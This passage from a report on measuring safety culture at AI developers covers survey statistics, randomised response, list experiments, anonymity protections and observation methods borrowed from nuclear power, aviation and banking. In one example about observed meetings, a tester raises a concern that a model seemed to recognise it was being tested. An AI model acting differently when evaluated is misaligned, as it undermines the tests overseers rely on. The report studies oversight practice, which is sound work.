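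The index also overstates agreement, because few people choose at random among all five options. Suppose that staff everywhere avoid the bottom two and spread their answers evenly over the other three. The expected variance is then (9 − 1) / 12 ≈ 0.67, and Team A's score falls from 0.75 to 1 − 0.5/0.67 = 0.25. Even high agreement doesn't prove that a team's safety culture is healthy. Its members may agree because they have all accepted the same lowered standard, or because they all fear that the company will identify them and so give the answer least likely to get them in trouble.

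A second statistic, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is roughly the share of the total variation in answers that lies between teams rather than within them. Edmondson found an ICC of 0.39 for psychological safety and 0.03 for how motivated people felt by their own work. So psychological safety was largely a property of the team, unlike motivation, which was almost entirely individual.

The ICC also shows how many answers a team score needs. The reliability of an average over *k* people is

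*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.39, eight respondents give a reliability of 0.84, but three give only 0.66. Small teams at an AI company are therefore hard to score reliably even if everyone answers. Rules that protect anonymity can also prevent the release of their results. Worthington and colleagues, for example, released no result for a group of fewer than eight.

The formula can also be used to estimate the ICC from a known reliability. Sorra and colleagues report a reliability of 0.78 for hospitals' scores on Communication Openness, with an average of 174 respondents per hospital. This corresponds to an ICC of only about 0.02, a rough figure because the hospitals varied greatly in size. Which hospital people worked at explained very little of how they answered, and the hospital scores were reliable only because so many people contributed. A company-wide average at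 an AI developer could be just as stable and reveal almost nothing about the team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

Duke's benchmarks also show more variation between work settings than between facilities. In the average hospital or other facility, about 62% of staff denied that it was difficult to speak up, and four in five facilities fell between 50% and 73%. For single work settings, such as a ward, the average was the same, but the corresponding range was 35% to 86%. Some of the extra spread is due to chance, which alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points for wards with ten respondents, compared with the 20 that Sexton reports. Still, an assessor who saw only the hospital's average could easily miss a ward where most people find it hard to speak up.

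The average also depends on who answers. Health IT Answers' *Studies, Surveys and Reports* describes a study of more than 245,000 respondents in which executives rated all ten areas of the hospital survey more favourably than staff in other roles. A company could improve its score by getting more managers to reply, so a board should ask for results by rank as well as by team.

### Why recent events make better questions

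Most items in these questionnaires are about general impressions, such as whether people "feel free" to do something. Respondents may have many relevant occasions to weigh, or none. An employee who has never disagreed with a superior can still report feeling free to do so. With a question about a specific occasion, such as "The last time you disagreed with a senior colleague about safety, did you tell them?", it is harder for respondents to describe how they think they should behave instead of what they did. An assessor may also be able to compare the answer with messages or minutes.

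Event questions also let researchers calculate the rate of silence among only those people who had to choose whether to speak up. Suppose that 10 people in a department of 40 disagreed with a senior colleague about safety in the last three months, and 6 of them said nothing. The rate of silence is 6/10, or 60%. Dividing by the whole department gives 15%, which looks far better, and this figure would fall further if disagreements became rarer, even if people who disagreed were just as likely to stay silent.

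Counting reports alone is not enough to measure silence. The US hospital survey asks how many patient safety events the respondent has reported in the past 12 months, and Sorra and colleagues found no significant correlation between the answers and any of the ten culture scores. With only 25 hospitals, they could have missed a modest link. But the count also depends on both the number of hazards and people's willingness to report them, so a ward with few reports may be safe or may have staff who don't speak up. It is better to ask people how many problems they noticed as well as how many they reported.

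Questions about specific events also have drawbacks. People forget events or remember them selectively. Serious disagreements may be too rare to give a stable figure. If 6 out of 10 people stayed silent, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so a company would have to combine data from several teams or quarters. An answer about a particular disagreement may also identify the person who gave it, so answers to these questions need stronger protection than answers to general ones.

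The agreement index is the wrong test for such questions because members of a team may have faced different situations and all answered truthfully. If one tester in a team of eight reports burying a finding and the other seven do not, their answers do not contradict that tester's.

### Ten questions for an AI company

The questions below are the author's adaptation for a frontier AI developer, and nobody has tested them. All refer to the last three months.

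| No. | Behaviour | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | When you last disagreed with a more senior person about the safety of a model, did you tell them? |
| 2 | Deference | Looking back at that disagreement, who do you now think was right? |
| 3 | Deference | Did you soften a written test result because a senior person was unhappy with it, without new evidence? |
| 4 | Silence | How many possible safety problems did you notice, and how many did you report to someone who could act on them? |
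| 5 | Silence | Did a colleague mention a safety concern to you that they had not raised with anyone who could act on it? |
| 6 | Silence | When you last raised a safety concern, did you get a decision or a reasoned answer? |
| 7 | Routine adherence | In the last safety evaluation you worked on, did anyone ask whether the usual tests suited that model? |
| 8 | Routine adherence | When you last closed a monitoring alert, did you look at the model's activity yourself first? |
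| 9 | Normalisation of deviance | Did your team skip, shorten or relax a safety test to meet a date, and had it done the same for an earlier model? |
| 10 | Normalisation of deviance | When your team last accepted a result outside a safety limit, did anyone compare it with the limit as first written? |

Question 1 changes the hospital item on authority from a general claim about colleagues to an event in the respondent's own work. Question 2 helps to separate sensible deference from harmful deference, though its answers will be biased in the respondent's favour because people tend to remember themselves as having been right. Question 6, on unheeded warnings, adapts the FAA item on feedback, and question 7 adapts the FAA item on challenging the way things are done.

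Staff may not notice that standards have slipped, but they can still report that the team shortened a test and had done so before. Questions 9 and 10 therefore ask about events like these instead of asking whether standards have slipped. The idea of breaking rules to finish on time, used in question 9, comes from NOSACQ-50.

A questionnaire should offer "this did not arise", "I don't remember" and "I prefer not to say" as separate answers. The hospital survey combines "does not apply" with "don't know", which is why its 22% on the authority item is hard to interpret. An assessor also learns something if many people on a team choose "I prefer not to say" when asked whether they contradicted a superior.

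### Testing the questions before relying on them

A company that rewords these questionnaires cannot rely on the reliability figures of the originals, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. When Sorra and colleagues first tested version 2.0 of the hospital survey at 44 hospitals, scores averaged 17 percentage points higher than on version 1.0. The researchers had randomly assigned the two versions within each hospital, so the difference came from the survey rather than the staff. They revised version 2.0 and reduced the difference to about seven points on most items. Worthington and colleagues advise organisations not to change the wording of the FAA survey between rounds. An AI company that rewrote its questions each year could report progress when its safety culture had not improved.

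Testing would start with pilot interviews. The hospital researchers had 56 staff complete the survey, in several rounds, and then asked them how they had understood the questions. At an AI company, interviewers would need to find out who employees think counts as "a more senior person". Some may think only of their line manager, while others may include a famous researcher who manages nobody but whom few dare to contradict. Employees might also interpret "safety problem" differently, as a model that helps with weapons or as one that is rude to customers.

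The next step is to try the questions on a larger group and find those that do not separate one team from another. The hospital researchers treated an item as uninformative if more than 90% of people answered it positively, and considered dropping it if more than 30% skipped it or chose "does not apply or don't know". These limits make sense for questions about general impressions but would be a mistake for questions about events, because if 3% of staff say they softened a test result for a superior, that may be the most important answer in the survey.

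Factor analysis then checks whether answers to items meant to measure the same thing vary together, and whether they are distinct from answers to the other items. If answers about deference and pay rose and fell together, the questionnaire would probably be measuring general contentment. The method needs several hundred people who have all answered the same items, so a single safety team is too small. It also works poorly for event questions, because many respondents will say the situation did not arise. A developer could include the four Communication Openness items as well, run the factor analysis on those, and check whether teams that score badly on them also report more silence in questions 1 and 4.

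The last check is a retest, which Sorra and colleagues did not include in their analyses. The company would put the same questions to the same people about two weeks later and see how many changed their answers. Both rounds must cover the same three months, with fixed dates. Otherwise, if someone had a disagreement during those two weeks, their truthful answer could change, and the company would wrongly conclude that the question was unreliable.

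## How can staff be brought to answer truthfully?

A retest shows whether people give the same answer twice, but someone who lies the first time can repeat the lie. Employees may understand a question about staying silent and still hide the truth. Most of their reasons for hiding it lead them to make the company look safer than it is, so an assessor has to address those reasons before trusting a good score.

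### Why staff shade their answers

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) sets out four conditions for a biased answer to a sensitive question. The respondent has somebody in mind, thinks this person could learn the answer, thinks this person prefers a particular answer, and expects harm to follow from giving any other. A survey that asks staff about their boss can easily meet all four conditions.

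Staff may expect their boss to learn their answers even when the company promises anonymity. According to SHRM, a US association for personnel managers, most staff surveys are confidential but not anonymous, and workers suspect that questions about department, job title, pay and length of service reveal who they are. For example, if only one senior researcher on an evaluation team joined this year, that person can be identified from their answers about team, grade and year of joining.

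Answering truthfully can cost staff at an AI company a lot of money. They often receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs only if they stay for a set period, so someone who expects to be dismissed for a critical answer also expects to lose those shares. A bad result that became public could also lower the value of their colleagues' shares. Dismissals such as those at OpenAI may make staff more afraid to answer truthfully. This is an inference from the four conditions, and the size of the effect is unknown.

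People like to give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias), and some want to look good even to themselves. An engineer loyal to the company's mission may not want to admit, even privately, to having let a danger pass, and anonymity does little to change that.

Blair and colleagues compared answers to direct and indirect questions from 30 years of research and found that the direct answers were typically biased by less than 10 percentage points, though this varied a lot by topic. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives corrected figures of about 14 points for overstated support for authoritarian regimes and close to zero for attitudes towards gay people. Most of this research concerns politics, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect in a company.

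Some staff answer, or refuse to answer, to send a message. Employees who want a new manager may describe a dispute as worse than it was, which lowers the score. If they expect a regulator or a newspaper to see the results, they may understate it instead. The American Postal Workers Union (APWU, 2021) complained that the US Postal Service had ignored 26 survey questions about listening to staff and improving the workplace, and had used the 27th, about pay and benefits, against employees in arbitration. APWU (2026) later urged members to boycott the survey so that management could not present an "inaccurate picture" of the workplace. But if the least satisfied staff stay away, the average score goes up.

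Managers may start coaching their staff once the score affects their pay. *Stop Employees from Asking for Good Ratings*, a blog post from the survey company Qualtrics, describes a friend of the writer whose boss told his team to rate him higher because the current scores were reducing his pay. The story is second-hand but plausible. Fora's opinion piece *Employee opinion surveys are deeply flawed. Here's why* describes gentler methods, such as chocolates or an early finish. A board that wants honest answers should keep the score out of managers' bonuses. It could instead reward managers for giving a reasoned answer to each recorded safety concern, though some managers might then discourage staff from recording any.

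### Hiding the answer with a die

Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, protects people by mixing their answers with chance. Take the question "In the last three months, did you keep quiet about a safety problem because of what a senior colleague might think?" Each employee rolls a die in private and follows three rules:

- On a 1, say "yes", whatever the truth.
- On a 6, say "no", whatever the truth.
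- On a 2, 3, 4 or 5, answer truthfully.

Nobody else sees the die, so a "yes" may only mean that the person rolled a 1. The assessor cannot tell who kept quiet but can estimate how many did. Let π be the true share and λ the share of "yes" answers. One person in six says "yes" because of the die, and four in six answer truthfully, so

λ = 1/6 + (4/6)π

and therefore

π = 1.5(λ − 1/6)

If 40% of staff say "yes", then π = 1.5 × (0.40 − 0.167) = 0.35, meaning that 35% of all staff kept quiet about a safety problem. If a separate question shows that 70% noticed a problem, half of those who noticed kept quiet.

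The die makes the estimate less precise. A standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. With 200 respondents, the standard error of λ is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 5.2 points for π. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would give a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200), or 3.4 points. To match that with the die, the company would need about 475 respondents.

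However, a direct question is better only if people answer it honestly. If fear lowers the direct figure from 35% to 25%, asking more people will not correct it. With 200 respondents, the die gives the smaller overall error if false denials would lower the direct figure by more than about four percentage points. The die is a poor choice for rare behaviour. If 5% of staff had softened a test result, the standard error would be about 4.2 points, nearly as large as the share being measured.

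The protection is also partial. In the example, 40 of every 100 people say "yes", and about 29 of those 40 did keep quiet. A manager who saw someone's "yes" could raise the estimated chance that that person kept quiet from 35% to 73%. Staff who work this out may not feel very safe.

### Do people follow the die?

Indirect questions often produce higher figures than direct ones. For vote buying in Nicaragua, Zhou (2019) cites a rate of 2.4% from a direct question and 24.3% from indirect methods. But a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who misunderstand the instructions can raise it too. A proper test of accuracy needs an independent record of the truth.

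Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro's *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* compared survey answers with the official result of a 2011 vote in Mississippi, where voters rejected a ballot measure declaring that life begins at conception. In the 19 counties studied, 65% had voted "no". Only 30% of respondents admitted this when asked directly, and almost 20% gave no answer. About a third of the same people also answered a version in which they tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes". The raw answers to this version imply that about 63% had voted "no", very close to the official 65%.

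This success may not carry over to a company. When the coin determined the answer in Mississippi, people had to give the socially acceptable one, while an employee who rolls a 1 has to give the embarrassing one. About 8% of people also got the procedure wrong on a practice question, answering "no" when "yes" was correct for everyone.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) reports a test in which randomised response failed. More than 6,000 people played an online dice game in which a false claim could win $2, and were then asked whether they had played honestly. In one version of the game, about 25% cheated, but randomised response gave an estimate below 5%, no better than a direct question. In another, about 5% cheated and the estimate was slightly negative. A share cannot be negative, so a substantial number of people must have ignored the randomised response instructions.

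This kind of disobedience makes the estimate much too low. If 35% of staff kept quiet, but everyone who rolls a 1 says "no" to be safe, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40% to 23%, and the estimate falls from 35% to 10%. *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021) also found that many people in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire did not follow the instructions for such methods.

In a variant called the crosswise model, people say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. This method can produce false positives. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* describes a study in which it estimated that 8% of respondents had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, though almost nobody should have had either. An AI company that used it to ask staff about softening test results could find a problem where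 none existed.

An assessor who uses a die should therefore start with a practice question whose answer is known, and should also check the share of "yes" answers. Even if nobody has anything to admit, about one person in six should say "yes", so a share well below that means people are ignoring the die.

### Letting the survey system add the noise

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, took the randomising out of respondents' hands. They surveyed 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by telephone. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the survey system recorded one in five "no" answers as "yes" and left every "yes" alone. A manager who saw a recorded complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it, but the researchers could recover the true share of complaints:

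π = (recorded share of "yes" − 0.2) / 0.8

After this correction, reports of physical harassment were 290% higher than the 1.5% rate found with direct questions, reports of sexual harassment were 271% higher than the 1.8% rate, and reports of threats were 45% higher than the 9.9% rate. The researchers had no independent record of harassment, so the increases don't prove that the new figures are right. But the method did not rely on workers to follow the roll of a die, so they could not spoil it by ignoring the result.

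Boudreau and colleagues argue that methods relying on the respondent's cooperation stop working when an organisation uses them repeatedly. Frightened staff stop giving a false "yes" when the die requires it, and managers learn that any remaining "yes" is probably real. If the system instead changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random, false complaints continue even if every employee says "no". However, staff then have to trust whoever runs the system to keep their promises about how it works.

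### Counting items on a list

A list experiment hides each person's sensitive answer in a total. The assessor randomly splits staff into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list might contain four harmless statements, such as "I attended a training course". The other group gets the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety problem". If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.95, the difference of 0.35 suggests that 35% of staff kept quiet.

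Blair and colleagues calculate that, in a typical case, the variance (the square of the standard error) of a list experiment is about 14 times that of a direct question. A list experiment would therefore need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With the same typical values and 200 staff, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so if the estimate were 35%, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

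Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, roughly halves the variance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used this design and checked how many people gave the highest possible count, because that count reveals their answer to the sensitive statement. Managers can also defeat the method by telling staff to report a low number.

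The table compares the methods for 200 respondents and a true share of 35%.

| Method | Standard error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered honestly | 3.4 points | Frightened staff may not be honest |
| System records one "no" in five as "yes" | 4.4 points | Staff must trust the host |
| Private die | 5.2 points | People may ignore the die |
| List experiment | About 13 points | Too imprecise for a small company |

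### Who holds the answers, and what managers see

Managers can also distort survey results after staff have answered. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public utility, had suppressed some negative findings about the work environment at its Watts Bar nuclear plant. The nuclear regulator had already found that employees there feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

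Management has a harder time interfering with a survey if an outside organization runs it, receives the answers directly, and has a contract that lets it report to the board without management's approval. The US nuclear regulator's inspector general, rather than its management, commissioned an outside firm to survey about 2,800 employees (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). In Bangladesh, an independent institute phoned garment workers outside working hours and let them choose a time when they could talk in private.

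Having an outside party run a survey does not guarantee that staff will trust it. USPS's *First Quarter Voice of the Employee Surveys are Coming Soon* told US postal workers that an independent party would receive their answers and return only summaries, yet their union later opposed management's surveys.

The host should also withhold results for very small groups. Worthington and colleagues set their minimum at eight for the aviation survey. The minimum should apply to the number of people who answered, since a team of twelve may return only three questionnaires. Readers can still work out some withheld results by subtraction. If the host reports that 3 of 20 people in a department kept quiet, and that 2 of its 16 engineers did, readers can tell that one of the other four kept quiet, even if the host withholds that group's result. To prevent this, the host has to withhold a second figure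 or merge some groups.

A minimum group size can hide a small but important team unless the host combines several quarters or similar teams. Removing team names from the questionnaire may gain little. In Bangladesh, it did not significantly increase reporting, and it would have kept the researchers from seeing how harassment was spread across teams. Among teams with at least one threatened worker, only 17% had a second one, so a host that waited for two people in a team to report the same problem would miss most such cases.

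### What a 30% response can show

None of these protections helps with people who don't reply. Suppose a company has 400 staff and 120 of them answer the survey. Of these, 24 say they kept quiet about a safety problem. The company might report a rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That margin is valid only if the 120 are a random sample, and the most frightened staff may be the least likely to answer.

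Calculating upper and lower bounds avoids this assumption. If none of the 280 people who didn't reply kept quiet, the true rate is 24/400, or 6%. If all of them did, it is (24 + 280)/400, or 76%. If they were twice as likely to keep quiet as those who replied, it would be 34%. Assuming the 24 told the truth, the survey shows that at least 24 people kept quiet, which may be enough for a board to act, but it cannot show whether most staff speak up.

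The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who did not reply. It is 70 percentage points here, and would be 37 with the 63% response rate in Bangladesh. About a quarter of US aviation safety staff answered the 2019 survey, so by the same reasoning it established only that at least roughly 12% of all such staff doubted that their agency made safety decisions regardless of outside pressure.

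The host can narrow the bounds by drawing a random sample of the people who didn't reply and trying hard to reach them. It can also check whether teams with low response rates give worse answers. Boudreau and colleagues checked this and found little connection between a team's response rate and its answers. Reminders should come from the host, because a reminder from a manager can feel like pressure to give a good score.

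### Checking that respondents are real employees

An open link to an anonymous survey lets anyone answer, including former staff and competitors, and lets one angry employee answer repeatedly. This is a particular problem for surveys run by outsiders, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative's. But stricter checks tend to make a survey less anonymous, because proof of employment, such as a work email address or a badge, usually also identifies the employee.

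The host can ease this conflict by checking identities in one step and collecting answers in another. In *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) asked 8,385 people in Egypt whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. The interviewers knew whom they were interviewing, but each person wrote the answer on an unsigned sheet, folded it and mixed it with others in a transparent bag. The results closely matched those of a list experiment and were about as precise as those of a direct question.

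An online survey can do something similar with a blind signature. The employee's computer creates a long random number and disguises it mathematically. A checker confirms that the person is on the staff list and signs one disguised number per employee. The computer then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and sends the number, signature and answers to the survey host. The host can verify the signature and reject repeats, but the checker could not link the number to an employee even if they saw it.

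Both methods can still reveal who answered. Employees may leave a trace if they answer on a company laptop or submit their answers a minute after the checker signs. The details of a particular incident can also identify the person who reports it, whatever the software does. But if the protection works, the host cannot go back to an employee who reports a serious danger and ask which model it concerns.

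## What do interviews, observation and outside culture reviews add?

An interviewer can ask an employee who didn't report a fault which model it affected and why they told nobody. Two testers who both tick "I said nothing" on a questionnaire may have had different reasons. One may have been afraid of the head of research, while the other may have assumed that somebody had already reported the fault. An observer can see whether the chair of a meeting answers a junior tester's objection or changes the subject. An assessor can ask a manager and a tester about the same decision and check whether their accounts agree.

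Nuclear power, aviation and banking have each developed a method for this kind of work.

### How a nuclear plant examines itself

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) explains how nuclear plants can study their own culture by reading documents, sending out a questionnaire, observing work and meetings, holding focus groups and interviewing people one at a time. A team of 8 to 12 staff from all levels usually does the work, with at least one safety culture specialist. The expert panel that examined Boeing after the 737 Max crashes also combined several methods.

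The team may read documents in advance, but otherwise it uses the methods in parallel, in no fixed order. The order matters in the analysis:

1. The team looks for themes in the results of each method separately.
2. It combines the themes, looks for contradictions and gathers more material if it needs to.
3. Only then does it compare the plant with the IAEA's description of a strong safety culture.

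The first step keeps the results of one method from biasing another. Interviewers who have already seen a bad survey score for openness may look for signs of fear and find them because they expect to. The third step comes last because people judge too quickly. If a manager dismisses a safety concern in a meeting, most observers will mark this as bad, but the manager may have dealt with the concern the day before. The IAEA wants observers to first ask what prompted the dismissal, how the others in the room reacted, and whether interviews or documents show the same pattern.

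The IAEA illustrates the method with an invented Plant X, so the example is not evidence that the method works. In the questionnaire, managers are very confident that key information reaches everyone, while staff under 25 feel that it does not. In interviews, a junior mechanic describes being thanked by the plant manager for admitting a costly mistake, but the maintenance manager has told supervisors to give warnings to people who keep coming back late from lunchtime walks. A survey average would combine these two attitudes to discipline into one middling score. The assessment team concludes that people at Plant X trust experience and expertise so much that they ask too few questions.

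The IAEA intends the method to help an organisation learn about itself and warns against using the results to compare organisations, so a regulator could not fairly use them to rank AI companies.

### Watching ordinary flights

Interviews still depend on what people remember and are willing to say. In the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), observers instead watch airline crews at work. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin began developing it in 1991 with FAA funding. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, explains the procedure.

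Management and the pilots' union first agree to the audit and promise that nobody will be punished for what an observer sees. A trained observer, usually a pilot, then asks a crew for permission to sit in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight. The crew can refuse without giving a reason. The observer does not record names, dates or flight numbers, and the forms go straight to the university. Afterwards, representatives of the airline and the union check the data and delete any recorded error that did not break a rule.

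Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, start from the idea that crews meet threats and make errors every day, and that what matters is how they manage them. The observer therefore codes a chain of events:

- **Threat:** a difficulty from outside the crew, such as bad weather or a late change of runway.
- **Error:** something the crew does or fails to do that departs from the rules or from what they intended.
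- **Response:** the crew catches the error, makes it worse or does not respond.
- **Outcome:** the error has no consequence, leads to another error or puts the aircraft in an unsafe state.

In the manual's sample form, a first officer with one month's experience on the aircraft forgets to set the speed markers for take-off while the captain rushes and keeps interrupting with casual conversation. The first officer then skips the checklist item that should have caught the mistake, and notices the unset markers only as the plane speeds down the runway. The observer codes the forgotten markers as a procedural error that drew no response and led to a second error.

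Observers can also see deviations that a crew no longer notices. In the same example, the pilots fail to check each other's altitude settings, and the observer codes this as intentional because it keeps happening. ICAO points out that incident reports miss such habits because people don't report what they consider normal. Observation is therefore one of the few direct ways to detect normalisation of deviance.

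Observation is less reliable for measuring deference, because observers can see whether people give way to a superior only if a disagreement arises while they are watching. Observers rate crews from 1 to 4 on "inquiry" (asking questions) and "assertiveness" (stating critical information with enough persistence). On the sample form, the crew gets good marks for inquiry, but assertiveness is left blank in every phase of the flight, presumably because nobody needed to insist on anything.

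One airline used the audit to guide changes to its checklists, procedures and training. Its crews caught 15% of their own errors in 1996 and 55% in 1998. The share of landing approaches that the audit classed as unstable fell from 34.2% to 13.1%. There was no comparison airline, and crews may have learned what observers liked to see. But flight data showed a similar decline in unstable approaches, so that improvement is probably real.

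### Psychologists in the boardroom

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, concluded from the 2008 financial crisis that checking figures was not enough. According to its *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, DNB began a new kind of supervision in 2010, aimed at the people who run financial institutions. The first recruits for this work included four organisational psychologists.

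*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how supervisors inspect a bank in four stages. First, they study the bank's situation and choose an important decision to examine, such as buying another firm. Second, they gather evidence from documents, board members' self-assessments, interviews and staff surveys. They also sit in on a board meeting, mainly to check their provisional conclusions. Third, they look for patterns, and colleagues who took no part in the inspection challenge their findings. Finally, they confront the board with the results and follow up on what it changes.

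By 2015 DNB had carried out 54 such examinations. The risks it reported included dominant chief executives, docile board members and senior managers who blocked dissent. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers later examinations of 19 banks in the euro area. At one bank, risk management was high on the agenda, but top managers gave close attention only to commercial successes. When staff turned down business because it was too risky, nobody at the top took notice, and employees inferred that sales mattered more. A survey might have found that staff knew the risk policy well without revealing how much they thought it mattered.

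At about half of the 19 banks, internal control functions, such as risk management, were not sufficiently involved in decisions. Critical discussion was especially limited at banks that took an optimistic view of their own risk culture, which is a reason to distrust a company's favorable assessment of itself. Existing concerns had prompted most of the examinations, so these figures do not describe banks in general.

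A reviewer can also blame personalities for a fault in procedure. Some boards consulted their control functions so late that even a brave risk manager could have changed little. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is wary of focusing too much on culture, because governance also shapes behaviour.

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, bankers and their advisers. The interviewees were generally positive about the programme, but the researchers judged its tangible effect "unproven". Some bankers complained that the supervisors gave too little attention to anyone below the top. People who agreed to talk may have differed from those who declined.

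### From interview notes to evidence

Thirty interviews can fill hundreds of pages, and a reader can find a quotation in them to support almost any conclusion. Researchers guard against this by coding, which means dividing the transcripts into passages and labeling each one. They write a codebook that defines each label and gives examples, and two people then label the same passages independently.

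A tester might say, "I thought the result was wrong, but my director had already told the board we'd passed, so I left it." One coder may label this silence and the other deference. It fits both definitions used here, so the codebook should allow two labels for one passage. The coders discuss such cases, improve the definitions and try again on new passages.

Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

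κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and *p*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Take 100 invented passages:

| | Coder B: silence | Coder B: no silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: silence** | 20 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no silence** | 5 | 65 |

The coders agree on 85 of the 100 passages, so *p*_o = 0.85. Coder A used the label for 30% of passages and Coder B for 25%, so *p*_e = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Many researchers would accept 0.63 but prefer a higher value.

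Kappa can be low for rare labels even when the coders nearly always agree. Suppose two coders read 100 passages. Both find silence in the same 2, each finds it in 4 that the other doesn't, and neither finds it in the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of passages, but kappa is only 0.29. Since serious cases may be rare, the coders should discuss each one in full. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two company insiders may overlook the same things.

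The IAEA opposes turning interview findings into numbers because it says this destroys their value, yet the team in its own fictional example counts how often each item comes up. Counting is compatible with the IAEA's objection if the assessor uses kappa only to check how well the coders agree, and does not present the number of passages as a measure of how often people at the company stay silent, because talkative people produce more passages.

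### Which meetings to watch in an AI company

The protocol below adapts the three methods to a frontier AI developer, but it has no track record. An observer would start with three kinds of meeting.

| Meeting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Evaluation sign-off, where staff approve test results | Does the person who ran the tests speak? Does anyone ask whether the tests suited this model? Does anyone soften the wording without new evidence? |
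| Release review | Who gives an opinion first? Does anyone name a result that would delay the release? |
| Incident call | Who proposes stopping the system? Does the group test its first explanation? Does the most senior person take over from the one who knows most? |

For every concern, the observer would note the speaker's rank, how directly the speaker knew the facts, the response and the outcome. Suppose a tester says the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The head of research replies that all models do that now, and the meeting moves on. If nobody acts on the concern or gives a reasoned answer, this is an unheeded warning rather than silence, because the tester spoke up. If the tester then says, "Fine, I'm happy to sign", but still believes the result is invalid, that is deference. The observer can't see what the tester believes, so has to ask afterwards.

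ICAO advises airlines to treat data from fewer than 25 crews as case studies. A developer may hold only a few major release reviews a year, so observers could describe what happened in each but not calculate a reliable rate. Evaluation sign-offs are more frequent, so observers would have a better chance of finding a pattern in them.

### Whom to interview, and what to ask

The IAEA suggests interviewing 5–10% of staff and a total of about 35 people. Both figures fit a plant with 350 to 700 employees. A developer with several thousand would need hundreds of interviews to reach 5%, so it makes more sense to pick a few recent decisions and interview people at every level who took part. For a release, the interviewees would include the engineer who trained the model, the tester, the tester's manager, the head of research and the person who gave final approval. Nobody should interview a friend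 or anyone in their own chain of command.

Interviewers can use the critical-incident technique, which asks for a detailed account of one event:

- When did you last want to stop something, such as a training run, a test or a release?
- What had you seen?
- Whom did you tell, and what did you leave out?
- What did you expect to happen if you said more?
- What happened in the end?

Interviewers should ask managers the matching question, "When did someone junior to you last try to stop something you wanted to do?" If three of five testers remember wanting to delay a release and their manager remembers no objection, the interviewer should find out why the accounts differ. The testers may have kept quiet, or hinted so politely that the manager didn't notice.

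Someone who answers "never" may work on a careful team or may have followed a routine without noticing any danger. The interviewer can then go through that person's last evaluation step by step and ask why the team ran each test. If the answer is "because we always do," that is a sign the team was following a routine.

### When people know that someone is watching

People behave better when they are being observed. The Flight Safety Foundation says pilots are under high pressure to fake their abilities in other kinds of check, where a bad result can hurt them. LOSA reduces that pressure by promising not to punish pilots, but they still want to look good.

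Bankers gave Conley and colleagues conflicting accounts of how supervisors' presence affected board meetings. One recalled that board members forgot about the supervisors after five minutes. A chief executive said that his colleagues acted strangely, and that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting so that the supervisors would not mistake them for dysfunction. Supervisors who then saw no disagreement could have concluded that the board was docile.

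An observer at an AI company should attend several meetings of the same kind and ask participants what they had decided beforehand. As with survey answers, unflattering evidence is easier to believe than flattering evidence. For example, a director who mocks a tester's concern in front of an assessor probably sees nothing wrong with doing so.

### Confidentiality and cost

Interviews are never anonymous to the interviewer, and a quotation in the report can reveal who said it, just as details in a survey answer can. To protect interviewees, assessors can merge several stories into one theme or ask the interviewee to approve the wording. They should not give managers the transcripts.

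The promise of confidentiality also needs an exception. The IAEA tells assessors to report potentially unsafe conditions immediately, and LOSA observers may speak up if they have a concern. An assessor who learns that a dangerous model is about to be released because of a false test result would also have to report it. Assessors should tell interviewees about this exception before the interview, even though it will make some of them more guarded.

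All three methods take far more work than a questionnaire. The IAEA's 35 interviews come to about 63 hours of conversation, or twice that in working hours if a second person takes notes. Observing 100 short flights takes about 50 working days, and preparing the data usually takes longer than collecting it. FINSIA, an association for finance professionals, reports that a DNB team of 13 experts made 100 assessments in eight years. If the team was always that size, this is about one assessment per expert per year. An AI company may release several models in a year, so it would need short, frequent rounds of observation as well as an occasional full review.

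### Reviewers who side with their host

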